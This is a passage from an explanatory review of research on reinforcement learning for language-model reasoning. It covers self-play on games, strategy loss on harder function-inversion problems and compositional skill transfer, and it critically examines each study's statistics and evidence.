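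The formula has no term for backtracking, but a decision to drop one approach and try another is a point where the text could have gone several ways, so it is likely to contain surprising tokens. With the bonus, backtracking on OlymMATH-Hard returned to its level after SFT, hypothesising returned to about 60% of its level after SFT, and the chains became shorter again. Average accuracy on the four puzzles was 57% with the bonus and 64% with ordinary RL, so the higher score in mathematics did not come from better puzzle solving.

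Another problem from the study asks for the minimum of (2 + 5y)(3x + z)(x + 3y)(2z + 5)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. In the published trace, the ordinary RL model applies a standard inequality to each bracket and finds that the expression is at least 480. It then derives contradictory conditions for reaching 480, but still answers 480. The bonus model starts with a worse approach, assuming that x, y and z are equal, which gives 784. It then checks unequal values and finds that the equal ones are not a local minimum, so it drops the assumption and gets the correct answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

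### How much the puzzle study supports

The researchers chose that example because it shows a clear change of course, but it isn't typical. The bonus model solved 16 problems that the ordinary RL model missed, with 24 successful attempts in total. Only 3 of the 24 contained a hypothesis and a backtrack close together. That is a higher rate than in the failed attempts (8 of 488), but the other 21 attempts succeeded without this pattern. The bonus may have helped mostly by keeping the model's solutions varied.

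For at least one of the 16 problems, a correct answer hardly shows a new ability. The task is to find the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron. In 14 of its 32 attempts, the ordinary RL model calculated correctly but gave the obtuse angle instead of the expected acute one. In its successful trace, the bonus model repeats the same calculation several times and then gives the acute angle by convention.

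Chance could also produce a difference of this size. The ordinary RL model solved 9 problems that the bonus model missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time. Pass@32 is unstable when success is this rare. A problem with a 2% chance of being solved per attempt has a 48% chance of being solved within 32 attempts, so two runs of the same model would get different results on it about half the time. On OlymMATH-Easy, the bonus model's pass@32 was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, at 71% against 73%.

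The step from SFT to ordinary RL has the same weakness. Contrary to the convergence that Yue and colleagues found, Maniparambil and colleagues argue that RL made new problems solvable. But by one count in their paper, only 13 problems were solved by both models, so about 16 were solved only after RL and about 10 only before it, and pass@1 barely changed.

The rise from 16% to 36% over the whole recipe is much harder to attribute to chance, and pass@32 on AIME 2025 and OlymMATH-Easy more than doubled. The starting figure is less certain because one table in the paper lists no correct traces for the original model, while a pass@1 of 1.5% would mean about 48 correct traces out of 3,200.

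The labels have limits too. The small labelling model learned from two DeepSeek models and agreed with them fairly well (an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect), but this score doesn't measure agreement with people. Labelling errors matter most for rare operations such as backtracking, which appeared in about one in 12 traces after ordinary RL. Maniparambil and colleagues treat the labels as a diagnostic aid and don't claim that the labels prove what caused each success.

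### Learning by playing against itself

Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base without a teacher on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (poker with a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently. The model learned through self-play, in which one network plays both sides and the prompt specifies which side it is on. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Because the opponent improves along with the model, the model keeps winning about half its games and always has both successes and failures to learn from.

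The two sides of a game aren't equally easy. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win there is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtract it:

average ← 0.95 × average + 0.05 × latest result

advantage = result − average

Each player's advantage is the reward for the game, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, minus that player's average reward. If the first player's average is 0.3, a win gives an advantage of 0.7 and a loss gives −1.3. The second player's average is then −0.3, so a win gives 1.3 and a loss gives −0.7. When the averages were not subtracted, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

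The researchers tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, on GPQA's science questions and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. They compared self-play with SFT on 25,000 games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before | After SFT on games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
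| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The averages for self-play varied by only about half a point over three repetitions with the 4B model, so the gain isn't an accident of one training run. More expert games didn't help the SFT model, which still scored 39.7 after training on 52,000 of them.

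In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found gains from self-play, using both cooperative and competitive games. They trained Qwen3-4B and mostly tested it in teams of models that debate or work together on benchmark questions. The teams improved by 3.5% on average and by up to 10.0% on AIME. When one model answered alone, the gains in mathematics were on par with SPIRAL's. Practice with other players may help a team of models in ways that a test of one model would not show.

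### Which strategies reappear in mathematics

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring ways of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, and it found three. By the end of training, case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation, which weighs each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%.

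A decision in Kuhn Poker shows how the game calls for both case analysis and expected values. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one of three cards, a jack, a queen or a king. Suppose the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip for certain. Calling wins 2 chips if your card is higher and loses 2 if it is lower. There are three cases:

- With a jack, you always lose if you call, so the expected result is −2. Folding is better.
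- With a king, you always win 2, so you should call.
- With a queen, you win only if the opponent is bluffing with the jack. If the chance of that is p, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. That is better than −1 when p is above 1/4.

For comparison, the paper shows a trained model looking for whole numbers m and n with m² + 2·3ⁿ = m(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The model goes through the values of n in the same way. For n = 0, 1 and 2 there are no real solutions, and for n = 3 the equation becomes m² + 54 = 15m, which gives m = 6 or 9. It then rules out every n from 4 upwards in a few words, on the grounds that the exponential terms dominate.

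That last step is wrong. For n = 5 the equation becomes m² + 486 = 63m, and both m = 9 and m = 54 solve it. The model used the strategy but never properly examined the final case. The paper's example of an expected-value calculation in mathematics also contains an error, because it multiplies the averages of numbers drawn without replacement as if the draws were independent. A strategy can therefore appear in a new domain without the skill needed to carry it out correctly.

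The percentages are also weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. Mathematics problems call for case analysis and pattern recognition anyway, so a high rate at the end of training doesn't show that games caused it. Only a rise during training would suggest that. The rate of expected-value calculation rose from 12% to 28% in mathematics and from 15% to 78% in the games. GPT-4.1 did the labelling, and one of its prompts asked for the clearest examples of reasoning transfer, which could bias the model toward finding some. Counting these strategies in the SFT models as well would show whether self-play adds more of them than imitation does.

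### Rewarding reasoning that could apply elsewhere

A model can win at poker by calculating or by following a rule of thumb such as "the king usually wins, so bet". Self-play rewards both equally, but only the calculation is any use in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to correct for this by having GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and give two scores:

new advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

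The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would make sense outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the turns. A win with an advantage of 0.7 gets no credit if the reasoning is a pure rule of thumb (φ = 0) and the full 0.7 if it is an abstract calculation (φ = 1).

However, multiplying by φ also scales the penalty for a loss, so the model receives the full penalty if it reasoned abstractly and none if it used a rule of thumb. φ therefore makes the model learn mainly from games in which it reasoned abstractly, but it favours abstract reasoning only if such reasoning also leads to more wins. The second score rewards good development directly, whatever the result.

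Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games and also reran SPIRAL. Across the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, the rerun of SPIRAL averages 37.5, the version with φ alone 40.8 and the full method 43.3. However, Liu and colleagues reported 44.5 for SPIRAL, which is higher than the full method's score, so a weak baseline could explain the whole advantage. The rerun may have been shorter, since Feng and colleagues report about 30 processor-hours of training, compared with 200 for the original.

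Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The AIME 2024 score doubled from 10% to 20%, or from three of 30 problems to six. Feng and colleagues compared five weights for ψ on the same benchmarks. The best was 0.2, and the other four gave averages between 38.9 and 41.7. On HumanEval, SPIRAL raised the programming score from 67.9% to 77.4%, and the new method added only half a point.

The scoring also brings in knowledge from outside the games. The instructions to GPT-4 describe transferable reasoning as the kind that applies to domains like mathematics and coding, and list phrases such as "by Bayes' theorem" as signs of it. The model still trains only on games, but it is now rewarded for reasoning in a way that GPT-4 associates with mathematics. Human raters agreed that the new model's reasoning about the games was more abstract. This shows that the reward had its intended effect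 on the reasoning, but not that abstract wording is what helps in mathematics.

### What the games may be bringing out

On the tests with the most questions, the benefits of self-play hardly depended on the game. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 47.2% on MMLU-Pro before training, and 57.7%, 57.7% and 57.0% after self-play on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation respectively. On MATH500, the three scores after training were within a point of one another. The benefits should have varied more if each game taught its own strategies, so whatever raised these scores was mostly common to all three games.

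One factor common to games and mathematics is learning to give a usable answer. At the start of SPIRAL's training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average, too few for a normal game of tic-tac-toe, so invalid moves must have ended many of them. The model wrote about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per move. By step 128, games lasted 7.6 moves and the reasoning had shrunk to 1,600 tokens. The model put its moves in a box, the same answer format that inflated the gains in Lyu's tests. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the base model worked examples in the prompt, and the SFT model had also practised on games. Format is therefore unlikely to explain all of self-play's lead.

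In other runs, the model played poker against a fixed opponent, either Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, instead of itself. It averaged 29.6 and 33.4 on the eight benchmarks, both below its starting score, while self-play on poker reached 43.4. Playing a game for a reward was therefore not enough to improve the model. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit the fixed opponents' weaknesses. But it also won no games against Gemini at first, so it had fewer useful examples to learn from. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper reports in one place that self-play beat the Gemini run by 5 points in mathematics, while its detailed scores show a lead of nearly 13.

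Pretraining probably supplied much of the ability that the games brought out. Ordinary RL on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, only 1.5 points higher than the games did. Both kinds of training probably made the model use what it already knew, because three simple games are unlikely to have taught it nearly as much mathematics as the mathematics problems did. Adding self-play after the mathematics training raised the score further, to 47.9, so the two don't have exactly the same effect.

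The differences between models fit this account. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points from the games. OctoThinker, a Llama model that other researchers had trained further on mathematical text, gained 8.0, although it was also a base model and so had more to learn about answering questions. Reasoning Gym's large gains in algebra after training on games came from a Qwen model too. Coin-toss rewards also improved an earlier Qwen model's mathematics, so a self-play run with winners chosen by coin toss would help measure how much of the gain depends on playing well.

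## Why a strategy learned in training can disappear on harder problems

After self-play on simple games, Liu and colleagues' model used case analysis in mathematics as well. But a model can learn a good strategy in training and then drop it when the problems get harder. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* with a task that requires working backwards through a small program. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to derive its answers step by step, but on harder problems it often went back to guessing whole answers.

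### Running a function backwards

Each prompt gives an output y and the code of a function f that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several different inputs x for which f(x) = y, without running the code.

As an invented example, suppose f replaces each digit of a three-digit string with the absolute difference between it and the next digit, and compares the last digit with the first. If the input is abc and the output y is 314, then a and b differ by 3, b and c differ by 1, and c and a differ by 4.

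Derivation works the digits out from these conditions. Since 3 + 1 = 4, the digits must either rise from a to b to c or fall from a to b to c. Starting from a = 0 gives 034, and repeatedly adding 1 to every digit gives 145, 256 and so on up to 589. The falling solutions run from 410 to 965 in the same way. This gives all 12 solutions in a few lines.

In enumeration, the model guesses a complete input, checks it, and tries another if it is wrong. For example, it rejects the string 123 because it gives 112. With 12 solutions among 1,000 three-digit strings, guessing in random order finds one after about 77 tries on average. That is slow but possible, whereas ten-digit strings have ten billion candidates.

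Pang and Wang trained the model with GRPO on 18 functions, each of which gives the same output for some different inputs. The outputs had 4 to 6 digits, and each prompt asked for two solutions. The score was the number of different correct inputs divided by the number requested, or by the number submitted if that was larger, so the model couldn't gain by simply submitting many guesses.

They then tested it on six unfamiliar functions at the same lengths, and on four harder sets. One required 3 to 6 solutions, one had outputs of 6 to 10 digits, and one combined the two. The last set used functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs.

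### From derivation to guessing

On unfamiliar functions at the training lengths, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its traces. It still scored above 80% when it only had to find more solutions. On the other three sets, it used derivation in less than half of its traces, and its score dropped to 6% on the length-changing functions.

Some of those problems have answers that are easy to derive. One function in the last set adds the first and last digits to make a new first digit, drops the last digit, and replaces each resulting value with its remainder when divided by 5. For the output 424331344, a solver can copy the output's last eight digits into the middle of the input and choose first and last digits that add up to 4, such as 0 and 4, which gives 0243313444. A random ten-digit string would work about once in two million tries.

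Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution. The functions in these new problems are bijective, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input, for example by reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. The mixed model was no better than the narrow one at the training lengths, but it did much better on the harder sets. These are the results on the length-changing functions, in percent:

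| Run | Score, narrow | Score, mixed | Derivation, narrow | Derivation, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 91.6 |
| First repeat | 5.7 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 95.1 |
| Second repeat | 4.1 | 18.3 | 50.8 | 93.2 |

The repeats used new random seeds and new samples of training problems, so the difference between the models is not an accident of one run. The difference is surprising because the added problems require one solution, while the tests require several.

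Another language model, Gemini-3.0-Flash, labelled the traces and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100. However, the labels depend partly on whether a trace succeeds. Gemini put traces that get stuck repeating themselves in a third category, even if they began with a sound derivation, and Pang and Wang count everything in that category as enumeration. Some of the apparent switch to guessing may therefore be derivations that broke down.

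A change of strategy also can't explain the whole gain. The narrow model derived in 48% of its traces on the length-changing functions and scored 6%, so at most 12.5% of its derivations succeeded. If it had derived as often as the mixed model at that success rate, it would have scored about 11%, well short of the mixed model's 25%. The mixed training must also have made the derivations better, unless the narrow model happened to guess on the problems that were easiest to derive.

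Losing a strategy on harder problems differs from learning a shortcut during training. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained the same Qwen model to find the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers and rewarded only the correct length. The model soon stopped writing out its reasoning. It gave the right length more consistently but remained poor at identifying the sequence itself. On a scheduling task, however, training improved both the count and the schedule. Pang and Wang's narrow model had to submit working inputs and mostly found them by derivation, so its training score did not indicate what would happen on harder problems.

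### What the controls rule out

The one-solution problems seem unlikely to have helped just by making training harder. The mixed model's training score lagged behind the narrow model's only at first, then caught up and ended slightly higher. Bijective functions are also easier to invert systematically. Undoing a reversal takes one pass through the string, while inverting an average of neighbouring digits can require trying several possibilities at each position.

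The number of functions in training does not seem to explain the mixed model's advantage. Pang and Wang added many-to-one functions to the narrow model's training until it had as many functions as the mixed model, but this did not help. They also repeated the main comparison with a different set of many-to-one functions. The mixed model again did better, most clearly on the length-changing functions, though this set was easier for both models and the narrow model's performance fell less on longer outputs.

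These controls don't show whether the particular operations mattered. The bijective functions mostly move digits around and add fixed amounts to them, which is useful practice for a problem like the one with 424331344. Adding more many-to-one functions doesn't provide the same practice. Part of the improvement in the derivations could therefore come from shared operations, as in Singley and Anderson's account of transfer between text editors.

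### How a reward for answers can favour derivation

Pang and Wang explain the choice of strategy by how much each step narrows the search. If Y is the set of all candidate answers and Y* the set of correct ones, a solver needs this much information to find a correct answer:

D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|) bits

In the invented example, D is log₂(1,000 / 12), or about 6.4 bits. Suppose that the model needs only one solution, and that at any point it could stop and pick at random from the candidates that are left. Each condition then improves its chances as follows:

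| Condition used | Candidates left | Chance of success | Change in chance | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.012 | – | – |
| a and b differ by 3 | 140 | 0.086 | +0.074 | 2.84 |
| b and c differ by 1 | 26 | 0.462 | +0.376 | 2.43 |
| c and a differ by 4 | 12 | 1.000 | +0.538 | 1.12 |

Ruling out one wrong guess leaves 999 candidates and raises the chance of success by only 0.000012.

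The change in chance matters because it equals the step's advantage:

advantage of a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

This holds exactly when the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and when training can credit each step separately. Among steps taken from the same starting point, one that rules out more wrong candidates gets more credit, but this need not be true of steps at different points in a solution. In the table, the first condition gets the least credit even though it provides the most information, because the chance of success is still small after it.

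GRPO doesn't credit steps separately. Pang and Wang prove that with large groups, its average update still points in the direction that step-by-step credit would give, scaled for each prompt by 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. This happens because the other steps vary from attempt to attempt, so their effects average out. The proof ignores the clipping rule and assumes all-or-nothing rewards, while the experiments gave partial credit.

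*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) finds that steps also receive implicit credit within a single group of attempts, but only where attempts share their opening text. If four attempts begin with the same equation and three succeed, that equation is in effect worth 0.75.

Neither result means that training rewards derivation itself. The credit for each step depends on how the model would continue from it, so writing down a useful equation gets no credit if the model can't solve it. A lucky guess gets the full reward. If 12 of 1,000 possible strings are solutions, 50 different guesses have a 46% chance of including at least one. If there is only one solution, the chance is 5%. Guessing therefore succeeds much less often on problems with one solution, while a good derivation still works.

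If this account is right, other ways of making guesses fail should also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang tried two on the original functions. In one run they cut the maximum answer length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, and in the other they banned certain digits at certain positions. Both runs led to more derivation on the harder sets, so the change of strategy doesn't depend on practising new operations. But the mixed model was still the most accurate overall, especially on the length-changing functions.

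The shorter limit tests the theory better than the digit ban, which rules out many wrong guesses as well as some solutions. If the first digit in the invented example can't be 1, 3, 4 or 7, there are 7 solutions among 600 permitted strings, so a random permitted guess succeeds 1.17% of the time instead of 1.20%. Something other than a harder search, such as having to consider the digits one at a time, may have encouraged derivation in the run with banned digits.

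### When the choice becomes visible

Pang and Wang also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a trace would use derivation or enumeration. They applied it at the start of the reasoning and again after 100 to 1,500 tokens.

A probe could succeed merely by recognising which functions usually lead to guessing. To account for this, the researchers compared its accuracy with that of probes trained on labels shuffled among prompts with the same function and test set. For the mixed model, the probes trained on shuffled labels reached 76% accuracy, well above the 50% expected by chance, so much of the strategy was predictable from the function and test set.

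For the narrow model, the probe beat this baseline before the model had written any reasoning (p < 0.001). For the mixed model, it did so only after the part of the trace that analyses the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the narrow model may start with a strategy already chosen, while the mixed model chooses one based on the problem.

The early signal doesn't prove that guessing is a fixed habit, because the model reads the prompt before it starts writing. The prompt includes the function's code, the output and the number of solutions requested. Some of these outputs are longer than others, even with the same function and test set. If long outputs lead to guessing, the probe could be detecting a response to the problem rather than a fixed habit. The mixed model also rarely guesses, so the probe had fewer examples of guessing to learn from, which makes an early signal harder to detect.

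Probe results are easy to misread. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Each kind came from its own dataset, so the probe may only have recognised the dataset. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed information about the source and format. This was bound to happen, because removing information about the source also removed what distinguished the kinds of reasoning. Their data therefore can't show whether the probe detected the reasoning or the dataset. Pang and Wang guard against this problem better by shuffling within each function and test set.

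*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested whether a probe detects a model's decision or just its next words. Right before a Qwen model mentioned a wrong candidate answer, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. It identified the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In another model, on a different task, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the candidate the model was about to mention. A probe for strategy might likewise detect how the model is about to phrase its opening sentence rather than its strategy.

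A more direct test would check whether the reasoning depends on the problem. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) take a reasoning trace and calculate which of 64 prompts makes it most probable. If the reasoning ignores the problem, this method picks the right prompt only about 1.6% of the time. They found that models trained to act over several turns can drift into templates that ignore the problem, even while their attempts at any one problem remain varied. They attribute this to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards, because those prompts provide little guidance from the task. Pang and Wang discarded prompts with identical rewards and still saw the loss of derivation, so this cause is less likely to explain their result.

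### The right strategy, badly carried out

Pang and Wang also trained models on mixes with 25% and 75% one-solution problems. Derivation became more common as the share of one-solution problems rose, but the even mix produced the most accurate model.

To find out why, they read the answers to 128 harder problems on which the models disagreed. The model trained on three quarters one-solution problems made execution errors in 32.8% of its answers, compared with 24.2% for the model trained on an even mix. It also gave fewer solutions than requested in 11.7% of cases, perhaps because it had less practice at finding more than one.

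In one of these problems, the function keeps a running total of the input's digits and, at each step, outputs the last digit of the total's square. One input that produces 119641 is 102189, whose running totals end in 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The model correctly set up the conditions on the totals and solved the first few. It then wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly" and answered 102864 and 926844. Both answers produce the first three digits of the output correctly but get the fourth wrong.

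### Mathematics and a box-pushing game

Pang and Wang tested the models on mathematics without any further training. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives the mixed model's change from the original model in points:

| Test | Before training | Narrow | Mixed | Change, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | +6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | +3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 | +15.0 |
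| Minerva-Math | 36.0 | 34.9 | 37.5 | +1.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.6 | 38.1 | 39.9 | +2.3 |
| MATH500 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 75.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 35.1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | +4.7 |

The mixed model has a higher average score than the original model, but the average gives every test equal weight whatever its size. The two AIME tests have 30 problems each, and AMC 2023 has 40. The mixed model solved nine more problems on these three tests, and those nine account for 87% of the rise in the average. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

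Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that scores on such small tests have a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when the same model samples its answers again. Pang and Wang avoided this variation by always taking the most likely next token, but they tested only one answer per problem. Their results are weak evidence that the mixed training improved mathematics.

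They also read the solutions and concluded that the mixed model was better at preserving the structure of a problem, while the narrow one was better at long calculations. In one AIME problem, b + 7 must divide 56. The mixed model listed every divisor of 56 and found both valid values of b, 21 and 49. The narrow model rearranged the condition, considered only the divisors of 7 and missed 21.

Some of their other examples don't fit this division. In a geometry problem that requires x to be greater than 7, both models first got x = 6. The narrow model detected the conflict and tried another arrangement of the points, while the mixed model stopped. The models differed here in monitoring and control, so skill at long calculations doesn't explain the result.

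In a separate experiment, Pang and Wang trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. With ordinary puzzles, its success rate rose to 24% in 60 training steps, then fell below 10% over the next 40. When they made half the puzzles stricter, allowing at most two moves more than the shortest solution, success climbed to about 30%. Aimless moves rarely succeed under such a limit, which fits the account of why guessing declines. But the stricter puzzles also used a smaller grid, and the researchers had no clear way to label strategies in this game. The experiment also didn't test transfer, since the model was both trained and tested on Sokoban.

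### Whether harder practice would have helped

The narrow model had only ever practised on short outputs, and its derivation may have been too weak for longer ones. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied this with a smaller Qwen model and arithmetic problems in unfamiliar symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations and others for the unknown starting value. The model first learned by SFT to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, on problems with 2 to 5 operations. It then went through RL on problems of the same length or longer ones. The table gives its accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 operations, in percent:

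| Training | Backwards only | Forwards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 operations | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| SFT, then RL on 6–9 operations | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

RL on short problems did not make either strategy work better on long ones. It helped only the model that knew both, which learned to choose the better strategy for each kind of problem. RL on long problems also improved how well the models carried out backward reasoning. None of the models learned a strategy that SFT had not shown them.

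This supports separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. It also suggests that practice on longer strings would have helped Pang and Wang's narrow model. But their mixed model improved on long strings without such practice, so training on harder problems isn't the only thing that helps.

### What one family of puzzles can establish

Pang and Wang's experiment shows that a model can score about 91% using a sound method and still abandon that method on harder problems of the same kind. Because the experiment used a single family of artificial tasks, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary mathematics or programming, where a single trace may combine several strategies.

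The choice of model also limits the result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, too low to study a loss of strategy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, and Pang and Wang set it aside because training had little left to change. They could still have tested it on the harder sets to see whether a stronger model keeps its strategy.

A model's ability before RL can change what the training does. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that several surprising effects, such as gains from random rewards, appear mainly when the model is already good at the task. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), RL improved both the strategy and its execution on probability problems about cause and effect. The gains over SFT were especially large on more complex questions, but only for models that could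 solve some of the problems before training.

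## Combining known operations, and the limit set by missing ones

A harder problem often requires only known operations, combined in a longer or unfamiliar sequence where each step uses the previous result. If reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations this way in general, the model should improve on any task whose individual steps it can already carry out.

### Two functions in a row

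*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 functions that transform a string of characters. One sorts the characters, another removes adjacent repeats, and another appends the string's reverse. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess what they do.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first predicted the outputs of functions from their code. The researchers kept the correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on them so that it had to memorize what each function did. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the function names, and RL rewarded correct outputs. One RL run used single functions, and another used functions nested two deep. The tests used functions that were not in the RL problems.

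Take the string "banana" and three of the functions, with sorting innermost:

- Sorting gives aaabnn.
- Removing adjacent repeats gives abn.
- Appending the reverse gives abnnba.

The order of the functions matters. "Banana" has no adjacent repeats, so removing repeats before sorting changes nothing, and the final answer becomes aaabnnnnbaaa. A solver has to start with the innermost function and apply each later one to the previous result instead of the original string.

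These are the accuracies after RL, in percent. All are approximate, and some come from reading the published curves:

| Functions in the problem | After RL on single functions | After RL on two-function problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | – |
| 2 | below 25 | 70 |
| 3 | near 0 | 30 |
| 4 | near 0 | 15 |
| 5 | near 0 | 5 |
| 6 | near 0 | 2 |

Before this stage, the model solved about 5% of the three-function problems and 1% of the four-function ones. Practice on single functions did not improve these results, while practice on pairs helped with sequences longer than any in training. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues found that such leads shrank with more attempts.

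Accuracy still falls by half or more with nearly every added function. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, as on single functions, all three steps would succeed 73% of the time and all four 66%. One likely reason for the steeper fall is that the strings change along the way. The model learned the functions on strings of 3 to 10 characters, and applying the function that appends a string's reverse twice turns 10 characters into 40.

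Supervised training on the same two-function problems did not produce this effect. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, collecting new ones each round, but accuracy on three-function problems rose by less than one point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a milder contrast in a Transformer trained from scratch on symbol-rewriting rules, where fine-tuning on correct solutions helped early and then levelled off. So training a model on its own text, which protects its old abilities, was not enough to teach composition here. RL also makes wrong answers less likely and samples new attempts at every update, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

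RL on pairs of functions changed the kinds of errors the model made. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. The starting model, the fine-tuned model and the model trained on single functions each ignored the nesting in more than half of their answers and misread its structure in more than a third. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the nesting, and its main error was getting a single function wrong.

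Llama's pretraining data surely included nested functions, so it is odd that the model ignored them. The first stage used 116,000 examples with one function each, which may have trained the model to apply only one. If so, RL partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with the code in view would show how much of the failure came from the first stage.

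### From strings to a number game

Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on Countdown, the arithmetic game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. None of the models had any RL on this game. Some had learned its basic operations by fine-tuning, and one had learned only the string functions:

| Fine-tuned on | RL on strings | Countdown with 3 numbers (%) | With 4 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
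| Strings only | One and two functions | Failed | Failed |
| Strings and Countdown | None | 17 | near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | One function | 20 | near 0 |
| Strings and Countdown | One and two functions | 35 | 6 |

RL on combining string functions doubled the score on three-number games, but only for a model that already knew the game's single operations. RL on single string functions added just three points, so RL on strings alone doesn't explain the gain.

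What carried over is less certain. The string problems state which functions to apply and in what order, while Countdown requires the player to find the right operations. The model may have learned to compose operations or to keep working after the first intermediate result. Either would count as transfer, and a control task with long answers but no nesting could distinguish them. The result also comes from one model and one pair of tasks, with 128 test problems per level.

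### Facts from memory and facts from the prompt

Everyday questions often require a model to combine something it remembers with something it has just read. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a controlled version of this task from invented biographies. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model must recall the rest from training.

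They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B in two ways. One version practised memory questions and context questions separately, and the other practised mixed questions directly. The scores are percentages on mixed questions:

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unpractised relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Mixed questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

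The two skills did not combine on their own, but when Cheng, Yin and colleagues added RL on 12,800 mixed questions, the model with both skills nearly doubled its accuracy in all three columns. Models with only one of the skills did not generalise well. Neither did models first trained on a small number of mixed questions, although their scores before RL were about the same as those of the model with both skills. Having both skills was therefore a much better guide to what RL could add than the starting score, which was a poor one.

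RL changed the type of errors the model made and delayed the first one. Before RL, 86% of errors concerned facts in the prompt, and the first error came on average 19% of the way through the reasoning. Afterwards, 70% concerned remembered facts, and the first error came on average 72% of the way through. The model had become better at linking facts from the prompt with remembered facts, and its memory now limited its performance.

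The separate skills were less basic than the word "atomic" suggests, because each already included questions that chain two to five facts. The model had practised chaining, and RL only had to teach it to chain across the two sources. The model also already had the operations needed for the "unpractised" relations. It knows from pretraining what an advisor is, and looking up someone's advisor works like looking up their spouse.

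### When practice on the parts is not enough

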